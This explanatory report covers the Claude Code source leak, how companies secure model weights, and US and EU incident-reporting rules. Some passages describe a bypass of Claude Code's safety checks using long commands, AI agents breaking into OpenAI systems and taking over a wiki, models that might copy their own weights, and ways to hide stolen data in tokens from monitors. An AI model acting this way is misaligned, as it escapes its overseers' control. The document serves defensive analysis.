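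The Copyright Office protected the author's text and the arrangement of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, but not the individual pictures. The same treatment would give Anthropic rights in the parts of Claude Code that people wrote and in how they arranged the whole. Those rights would probably be enough to stop someone from posting all the files unchanged, but they would be much less useful against a rewrite that borrowed particular functions written by Claude.

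Anthropic didn't have to resolve this before sending its notice, since GitHub doesn't investigate who owns the code. It would face the question in a lawsuit, because the owner of an American work normally has to register the copyright before suing, and the Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any substantial AI-generated material. The same uncertainty affects Claw-Code, since Codex wrote much of it.

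Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, because it had defended its use of other people's books to train Claude. Ball (2026) argued in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* that a company can consistently say copyright allows one use and forbids another. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, the judge found that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies. Neither the ruling nor the settlement addresses whether a person may republish or translate a leaked program.

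As of December 2026, no ruling or settlement was publicly known on the Claude Code copies, Claw-Code or Anthropic's ownership of the code. Claw-Code was still online at the end of April, a month after the takedown of the direct copies.

### Malware and newly found flaws

Within 24 hours of the leak, criminals began using it to spread malware. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes GitHub repositories that promised the leaked source code, sometimes with "unlocked enterprise features". Some appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak. The download contained a program that installed Vidar, which stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which let the criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

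The criminals had been running the same scheme since at least February 2026, using the names of more than 25 products. When GitHub removed a repository, they opened another account and used a different name. They didn't need Anthropic's code for the scheme, but the Claude Code leak gave them a new name that many people were searching for.

Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. Most of the rest may have been real copies, rewrites or discussions. Even a few malicious repositories could attract many visitors by ranking high in Google's results. Removing the real copies may also have made the fakes easier to find.

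Attackers also targeted people who had the real code and needed to download other packages to compile it. They registered npm packages with names similar to the ones these people might look for, according to *Claude Code Source Leak*.

Outside researchers also used the code to look for flaws. In early April, the security company Adversa AI reported that Claude Code skipped some of its safety checks when a command had more than 50 parts, so an attacker might hide a harmful instruction at the end of a long command. The fix is for the harness to check every part or refuse any command too long to check. Straiker, another AI security company, identified possible attacks on the way Claude Code manages the text it sends to the model, and suggested fixes.

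Some of the problems concerned cost. Browne said caching bugs made some users consume 10 to 20 times as many tokens as they should have. A Reddit user reported using the leaked source and Codex to find and fix the cause of excessive token use.

### Questions from Congress

On 2 April, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported that Gottheimer asked about Claude's capabilities, the risk of malicious use and how vulnerable the company was to further attacks. He also asked why Anthropic had loosened some of its internal safety rules.

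Gottheimer's main concern was that US national security agencies rely on Claude and would lose an advantage if someone replicated it. The leak made it easier to replicate the harness but not the model. His separate warning about Chinese companies distilling Claude is more relevant to the model, and the leaked code did reveal some of Anthropic's measures against distillation.

Axios quoted Anthropic's original statement about the leak, made two days before the letter. The statement did not answer Gottheimer's questions about future attacks or safety rules, and Anthropic has not published a reply to the letter.

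### Responding to a leak

A company that discovers a leak can't know at first how many people have noticed. It should act as if it can still contain the material while also preparing for the possibility that it can't. The best order is roughly this:

1. **Withdraw the material.** The company should remove the package and look for the same files elsewhere, such as in older releases or an open storage account. This is most valuable before anyone announces the leak. Once copies are circulating, it mainly protects the company from giving the code to even more people.
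2. **Revoke any credentials in it.** If the material contains a key to something important, this should come first, since it works however many copies exist. The company should also check its login records for earlier use. Anthropic said that its leak exposed no credentials, so it could concentrate on the other steps.
3. **Assume that outsiders know the design.** Engineers should list everything that works only if nobody knows about it, such as the fake tools or a hidden exception in the permission checks, and replace it where they can. Managers should also expect competitors to know about unreleased features. This step doesn't recover anything, but it prevents the company from relying on a secret that no longer exists.
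4. **Patch the flaws that the code reveals.** A patch protects customers who install it, even though the old source stays public. The company is competing with attackers who can search the same code with AI agents, so it should start with the checks that stop the agent from running harmful commands. It should also make it easy for outsiders to report what they find.
5. **Warn users.** Trend Micro's evidence suggests that the first warning should go out within hours. It can be short: install the product only from the official source, and don't download anything that claims to be the leaked version. If the company waits until it has finished its investigation, criminals may reach some users first.

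The company can start sending takedown notices as soon as it has a list of verified copies. The notices make the code harder to find by accident and show established competitors that the owner still claims its rights, but they won't remove the code from the internet. A broad takedown adds little protection because determined people already have copies, and it risks taking down the work of outside developers who might otherwise help find flaws in the code.

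## Protecting model weights

Developers guard model weights differently from source code, partly because few people need to read them. Engineers regularly read and edit source code, while a researcher testing a model sends it questions and studies the answers, usually without seeing the weights. RAND therefore considered weights easier to secure than a model's architecture, which many engineers have to know in detail.

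Developers also can't monitor a stolen copy of their model, and a thief can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quoted Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who called the safeguards on downloadable models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. A thief can bypass the safeguards on a stolen model in the same way.

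A company can cancel a leaked key and rewrite a leaked program, but it can't change model weights on someone else's computer. Newer models will overtake a stolen one, perhaps within months, and reduce its commercial value. But a stolen model that can help someone make a weapon will still be able to do so years later.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the files where anyone could download them. RAND's count of one irreversible leak, or arguably two, refers to LLaMA and a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024.

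The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That takes just under three hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so the model's size did little to slow its spread.

Before the leak, Meta had given the weights to outside researchers. Mistral's chief executive blamed his company's leak on an employee of an early customer. Neither company's internal security could have stopped a person who already had a copy.

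In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. RAND notes that a company gains nothing by guarding its own copies of weights it has published.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including national security officials and senior security staff from leading AI companies.

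| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access limits, access logs and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making moderate, opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, with a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying, and two independent layers of security |
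| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state cares about the target. SL4 is meant to stop operations that leading states can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the handful they prioritize most. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

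The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A company that has every measure listed for SL4 therefore can't be sure of stopping the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. RAND intended the lists as a starting point for security teams, not a test to pass.

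### 38 ways to steal a model

RAND also listed 38 ways an attacker might get closer to the weights and sorted them into nine groups. It found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems.

| Group | Routes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Using a key that somebody left exposed |
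| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a mistake in its code |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training another model on the model's answers |
| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on a connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier that has access |
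| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Several of these routes match incidents at AI companies in 2025 and 2026. The forum that gave outsiders a way into OpenAI's repository ran an outdated image library, an xAI employee left a key on GitHub, and a poisoned software package reached a Mistral developer. Nobody is known to have obtained weights in those cases, but an attacker seeking weights could start the same way.

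Strong protection against one group of attack routes does little against another. Encrypting one copy of the weights, however well, doesn't protect a second copy on an unprotected server. Eight of the routes are probably feasible only for state hackers, so a company that plans only for ordinary criminals may not have considered them. RAND's experts agreed least about what state hackers can do, because the evidence is often secret.

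### Work since 2024

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework to the methods behind AI models, which are harder to contain than weights. They identified 44 attack routes and proposed a separate five-level scale.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, is working on Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest security level for model weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centers and national security. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

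The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They are designed against an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay on a network with no outside connections, in windowless rooms that are shielded against radio signals and contain no wireless devices.

Customers can't access a model on such a network over the internet. RAND had assumed that most leading models need to be available online. The newer draft is mainly for a company whose AI does most of its AI research, because such a model may be more valuable for internal use than as a product.

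The draft acknowledges that nobody knows whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state. Its contributors include security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI and the former security chief of Google DeepMind, but their involvement doesn't mean that their companies have adopted it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

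### Central storage

Every other control depends on knowing where the weights are. A company can keep them on a few dedicated servers, record each copy, and let staff work with the model through software that returns results but not the weights. For example, a researcher could use the software to train the model on new data and test the new version without handling the weight file.

This protection fails if somebody makes an extra copy of the weights for convenience. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 work said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become less common. An ordinary portable drive can hold a terabyte, and a thief who took such a laptop wouldn't need to get past the data center's defenses.

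Companies also run their models in other companies' data centers. In a report from the same month, Anthropic said it required these partners to have equivalent controls. That's sensible, but Anthropic depends on how well each partner applies them.

### Two-party authorization

In Anthropic's 2025 system, an employee who wants direct access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, explain why they need access and get someone else's approval. The permission expires automatically.

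A rough calculation shows how much this helps. It assumes that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of deciding to steal the weights or losing control of their account. The table gives the chance that enough people do so in the same year.

| People with access | If one person can copy the weights | If it takes two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |

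Reducing the number of people with access to the weights and requiring a second approval both help a lot. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

The calculation assumes that the two people fail independently, but a thief may recruit a colleague, and a flaw in single sign-on could give an attacker both accounts. The second person may also approve requests without reading them, as many Claude Code users seem to do. The real risk then moves back toward the middle column.

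The SL5 draft requires at least one of the two people to have passed the company's strictest vetting. It also suggests splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can unlock the weights alone. A rule in an access system is easier to get around than a split key, because an administrator may be able to change the rule.

### Approved software only

The servers that answer customers use the weights constantly, so people can't approve every use. Companies can instead allow only programs on an approved list to run on those servers, much as an npm package can be limited to a list of permitted files.

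Under the SL5 draft, the machines that hold weights run only programs that reviewers have tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't type new code directly into those machines. They try out experiments, including ones an AI has written, elsewhere on the isolated network and submit the code for review if it needs the weights. This would slow down researchers who are used to changing a line and running the program again.

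The signature shows only that someone approved the program, which may still have a flaw. Its next update may also contain malicious code that the reviewers miss. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that an attacker might get data out by combining several permitted operations, even if each is harmless alone. They suggest allowing only larger operations that reviewers have checked as a whole.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it also used lists of approved programs on employees' computers. It said that the lists and its monitoring software blocked "less sophisticated malware", and that such controls had proved particularly effective across the industry against unauthorized or malicious programs.

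### Encryption during use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. To run the model, however, the computer needs the actual numbers, and an intruder who controls the computer may be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap:

1. The weights arrive at the AI chip in encrypted form.
2. The chip proves to the system that holds the key that it is genuine and runs approved software.
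3. The system releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer can't read.
4. The chip encrypts its results before sending them out.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. The memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection may also defeat the chip's. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. New security features take years to add to a chip, and AI companies have to ask for them while the maker is still designing it.

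Confidential computing also relies on the software the company has approved being secure. If that software has a flaw that lets it send out the decrypted weights, the chip won't stop a thief from exploiting it to steal them. The company therefore needs to limit how much data can leave its systems.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave a protected network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. So the limit works even against attacks the company hasn't thought of.

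The table compares a terabyte of weights with a 60-megabyte archive of source code, about the size of the Claude Code source map.

| Outgoing limit | One terabyte of weights | 60-megabyte source archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection | 13 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 52 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 86 minutes |

The last two rows are based on a limit that spreads the data evenly over the day. If the limit caps only the daily total, someone could send the source archive out at full speed and use 6% of a one-gigabyte allowance.

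Even a strict limit therefore does little to protect code. To make the archive take 1,000 days as well, the company would have to limit transfers to 60 kilobytes a day, or about 10,000 words. Engineers couldn't work on a network like that, so companies have to protect code mainly by limiting who can open each repository.

The 1,000 days for weights is also too optimistic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of performance, so a company shouldn't base its limit on the full size of the file. At that ratio, stealing the terabyte of weights would take about 63 days. If monitoring had a 1% chance of catching the theft each day, a thief who needed 1,000 days would almost certainly be caught, while one who needed 63 would succeed slightly more than half the time.

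RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether companies can set low limits on outgoing data without harming customers. Suppose a chatbot sends 5,000 words a day to each of 10 million users. At six bytes a word, the answers total 300 gigabytes a day, so the limit has to be at least that high. A thief who used the whole allowance would block customers' answers, and someone would notice. But if the company set the limit 10% above normal traffic, a thief could use the spare 30 gigabytes a day to steal a terabyte of uncompressed weights in about 33 days.

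The company can improve on this by compressing the answers before sending them, because text is generally much easier to compress than weights. If the answers shrank to a tenth of their size, the spare capacity would fall to 3 gigabytes a day, and the terabyte would take 333 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests letting the strongest model give only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full text for the customer.

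Limits on outgoing data add up across data centers. If ten sites each hold the weights and let out 1 gigabyte a day, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth from each and finish in 100 days. Carrying a disk out of the building avoids the limit. If the limit is only a software setting, an intruder may be able to raise it, so Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it.

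An intruder might also hide stolen data in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to a customer's request, so that the server can't send data unprompted. The company can also check whether the model would have given those answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a way to do this continuously with few false alarms. It found that some attacks could hide a few hundredths of a bit in each token and go undetected for at least 250 answers.

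At 0.03 bits per token, sending a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit secret key would take fewer than 9,000. Checking answers can therefore make stealing a whole model extremely slow but fail to catch the theft of a password.

### Monitoring insiders

Some employees' jobs require access that would let them get around the other controls. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Companies can vet people before giving them access, record what they do with it, and investigate unusual behavior.

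The SL5 draft sorts staff into five groups according to what they can access. The lowest group gets basic background checks and periodic monitoring. The company interviews members of the highest group and people who know them, and closely monitors the members' use of the most sensitive systems. Only members of this group may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must always be present.

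Most alerts from employee monitoring are false because thieves are rare. Suppose one of 5,000 employees is stealing, and the system flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff. It will flag about 50 honest people and probably the thief, so a flagged employee has less than a 2% chance of being guilty. A company that accused everyone it flagged would quickly lose its staff's trust, but if it ignored most alerts, it might miss someone like Linwei Ding, who uploaded files from Google for almost a year.

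A company can create a file that looks like a copy of the weights and wait for somebody to open it. Such decoys produce fewer false alarms because honest employees have little reason to open them. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used decoys, called honeypots, but didn't say whether any imitated weights.

NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, notes that some insider crimes follow visible conflicts at work. It suggests using personnel records to decide whom to monitor and warns that this raises privacy concerns. An employee with a grievance may also be trying to report a safety problem, so a company that monitors its critics most closely could discourage employees from reporting such problems.

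The draft also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model might try to copy its own weights or help someone else do so. Egress limits and rules on approved software apply to models as well as people. Companies can't run background checks on a model, so they have to rely on testing it and monitoring what it does.

### What the companies say they do

Anthropic published a detailed list of controls in May 2025, when it introduced a set of protections called ASL-3. The list included two-party authorization, approved software and limits on outbound data. Anthropic called the data limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them over time until copying the weights unnoticed became very difficult. About 5% of its employees worked in security or related jobs.

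Anthropic's ASL-3 standard didn't cover state hackers who specifically target the company. The only employees it covered were "basic insiders," who had no access to systems that process the weights and couldn't request it. It therefore didn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders more broadly.

Anthropic's later documents suggest that its controls have since changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by its own models. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks drove more of the report's changes than anything else, including those to the appendix on weight security.

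Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety policy, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendations refer to RAND's SL4. SL4 is well above what ASL-3 promised, but recommending it to the industry does not mean Anthropic claims to have reached it.

OpenAI tightened its controls after AI agents broke into its research infrastructure in July 2026. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI now runs untrusted code in stronger sandboxes and has redesigned its network so that an intruder who takes over one task must get past another barrier to reach the internet or internal networks. While its more capable models train or take tests that involve tools, automated systems monitor them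 for signs of data theft and other harmful behavior. Staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

These measures would also make it harder to steal weights, because a thief needs a route out of the network. But neither SecurityWeek nor Brockman's post about OpenAI's defenses mentions a limit on the total data leaving the company's servers or a rule about who may copy the weights, though OpenAI may have both. OpenAI has said its weights are not in its main code repository, which at least keeps them away from most engineers.

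Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale to set its security targets. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These targets are easier to compare with other companies' than Anthropic's, which use a separate scale, but outsiders can't tell from a target level which controls are in place.

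xAI's published commitment was weaker. In its August 2025 risk framework, it said that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Even if that was true, it would correspond to SL3 at most.

The Chinese company Moonshot releases the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download, so it doesn't need to keep them secret. It still has to protect the weights of its unreleased models and keep attackers from replacing the public files with altered ones.

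### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic said in 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also held several security certifications that required audits, including ISO 27001. The review and certifications show that outsiders examined its security program, but a certificate for the whole program is weak evidence that a particular egress limit works. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* states that Anthropic uses egress limits, but it cites Anthropic, so it isn't independent confirmation.

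Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have mostly covered subjects other than the protection of model weights. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February 2026 report's section on AI doing AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw unpublished evidence and passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

According to appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, six METR employees will work inside Anthropic with company computers and access to internal development systems, but not to the models' architecture or confidential customer data. This is unusually broad access for outsiders. Anthropic can ask for passages to be removed from METR's findings but can't block publication. appdated doesn't mention any plan to test the protection of the weights.

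Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of the risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August that the trust had not yet requested one.

Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business software but, according to Anthropic, did not reach the weights. The break-in is the closest thing to a public test of Anthropic's defenses, and it is modest evidence that the company can keep a small, skilled team from reaching the weights in a few days. A state could spend years on the attack and could also try to recruit an employee.

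## Legal duties and voluntary commitments

Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine leading AI developers that fail to protect their model weights. California makes them publish a description of how they protect weights, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. None of these rules deals specifically with source code.

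### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The duties are mandatory, but companies can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, so it must show compliance another way.

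The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers weights. Each company must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and an outside group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That group is roughly the attacker that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The code doesn't name state hackers, but companies must also plan for any other attackers they expect.

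The required measures are similar to RAND's. Companies keep a record of every copy of the weights, encrypt them, limit which people and programs can use them, and get outside security reviews where the risk is high enough. A company can substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. The code's definition of insider threats includes "accidental model leakage", so a company also has to guard against leaving its weights in publicly accessible storage.

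The code has no measures specifically for source code, but its general rules on logins, software updates and suspicious emails help protect source code because they protect the whole network. The code also exempts the weights of any model that is less capable than one the public can already download. As better open models appear, more of a company's older models become exempt.

Companies send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, a full report on each model, including its security measures. They publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. If an outsider takes the weights, the company must send a first report within five days of learning of it, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

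A company could argue that the five-day deadline for stolen weights doesn't apply until the theft causes enough harm to count as a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act's definition, which takes precedence over the code, lists harms such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but not stolen weights. The drafters probably didn't intend this reading, because it would leave the deadline with little purpose.

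The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office can demand information, test a model, order changes to it or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

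The office sent its first formal questions in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered model security, and dates it to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in these matters.

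### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. A company can remove details that would reveal trade secrets or weaken its security, as long as it explains what kind of information it removed and why.

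Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident puts someone in imminent danger. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

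New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act copies most of California's definitions, including the injury test for stolen weights, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

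An earlier version of the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, was much broader. It counted the theft or "inadvertent release" of weights as a safety incident if there was demonstrable evidence that this increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

Both state laws face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a court or Congress could.

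### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
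2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

On 3 December, the White House announced dates for this work. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce the controls. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee review their compliance by then.

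The published summaries mention no duty to protect weights or source code, or to report incidents to the government. Under the accord, companies are asked to stop their models from hacking into systems, which would cover a model that tried to steal its own weights but not a human thief or a packaging mistake.

No agency enforces the accord, which Trump called morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. One company's auditor could therefore examine its network security while another's checks only how its models behave, and both companies could truthfully say they had passed.

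### The rules applied to three events

Suppose a listed American company earns $2 billion a year, sells its models in the EU, California and New York, and has signed both the EU code and the accord. It trained its best model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. On Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers one of these events:

| Event | Report under the EU code | Report to California and New York | Report under the accord |
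| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A packaging error publishes the harness of its coding agent | Probably none | None | None |
| Criminals steal its training code, but no weights | Unclear | None | None |
| Criminals copy the weights of its best model | By 6 March | Only if someone dies or is injured | None |

Under the EU code, the company would still have to update its report on the model if the leaked harness code showed how to get around a safety measure that the company had relied on in its risk assessment.

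The theft of training code is harder to classify. The EU code's definition of weight exfiltration includes a model's "associated assets", but the code doesn't define that term. A regulator could argue that it covers training code, while the company could argue that it means files stored with the weights, such as the settings needed to run them. The deadline also applies to breaches that the company's model helped cause, a condition that fits a break-in by the company's own AI agent better than one by human criminals.

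The two state governments might never learn of even the theft of weights. If someone used the stolen model to hurt people in October, the duty to report would begin only when the company learned of the connection, at least seven months after the theft. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't clearly require an earlier report, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

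The states could still penalize the company if the theft succeeded because the company hadn't followed its own published framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million in each state. The EU could fine the company up to 3% of its revenue, which is $60 million.

Source code therefore gets less legal protection than weights in all three places. This makes sense for a harness, since these laws aim to prevent catastrophes and a harness can do little harm without a model. It is harder to justify for training code, because stolen methods can be valuable to a rival. None of these rules clearly requires a developer to tell anyone that its training code was stolen. Trade-secret law lets the developer sue the thief but doesn't require it to warn the government.

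### When a listed company must tell investors

Securities law treats weights and source code alike, because the duty to disclose depends on an incident's importance to investors. Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision. The SEC said when it adopted the rule that accidental exposures can count as incidents.

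In the example, a company that decided on 1 March that the theft was material would have to disclose it by Friday 5 March, a day before the EU deadline. The theft of its best model's weights would probably be material if the company mainly sells access to that model. The harness leak is less clearly material. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could probably publish one tool's code by mistake without much effect on its value, but the same mistake could be material for a company that earns most of its money from a coding agent.

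The disclosure must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response, and the US attorney general can delay it to protect national security or public safety.

A company can also face lawsuits for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018, Alphabet discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' data, and then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

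### Should companies report more?

The main argument for wider reporting is that other companies could learn from each failure. If Anthropic had published a short account of its first source-map leak in February 2025, every company that uses npm could have checked its packages for the same mistake. Anthropic would also have been under more pressure to add a check before the second leak. Early reporting also preserves evidence. The EU code's drafters noted that information about an incident's causes is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company realizes it needs it.

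Other companies can learn from a report to a regulator only if the regulator shares its lessons. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. New York will start publishing in 2028. An engineer couldn't tell what to check from a statement that, for example, three companies had incidents involving model weights.

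The states have good reason to keep the reports confidential. California's legislature found that the details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. An attacker could learn, for example, which outdated library a company uses or where it stores its weights. Releasing the details only after the company has fixed the problem removes most of this danger, although some weaknesses, such as those in AI chips, take years to fix.

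Reports of small incidents could also strain the regulators. The EU code's drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. If 15 companies each reported two leaked keys or misplaced files a week, the AI Office would receive 1,560 reports a year. If each report took one working day to handle, that would occupy about seven people full time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, so about a fifth of them would be taken away from more serious matters. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

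Companies sometimes report incidents when they may not have to. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026) argued in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event doesn't clearly meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Hennis thought it helped that signatories of the EU code agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has revealed when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was prompt.

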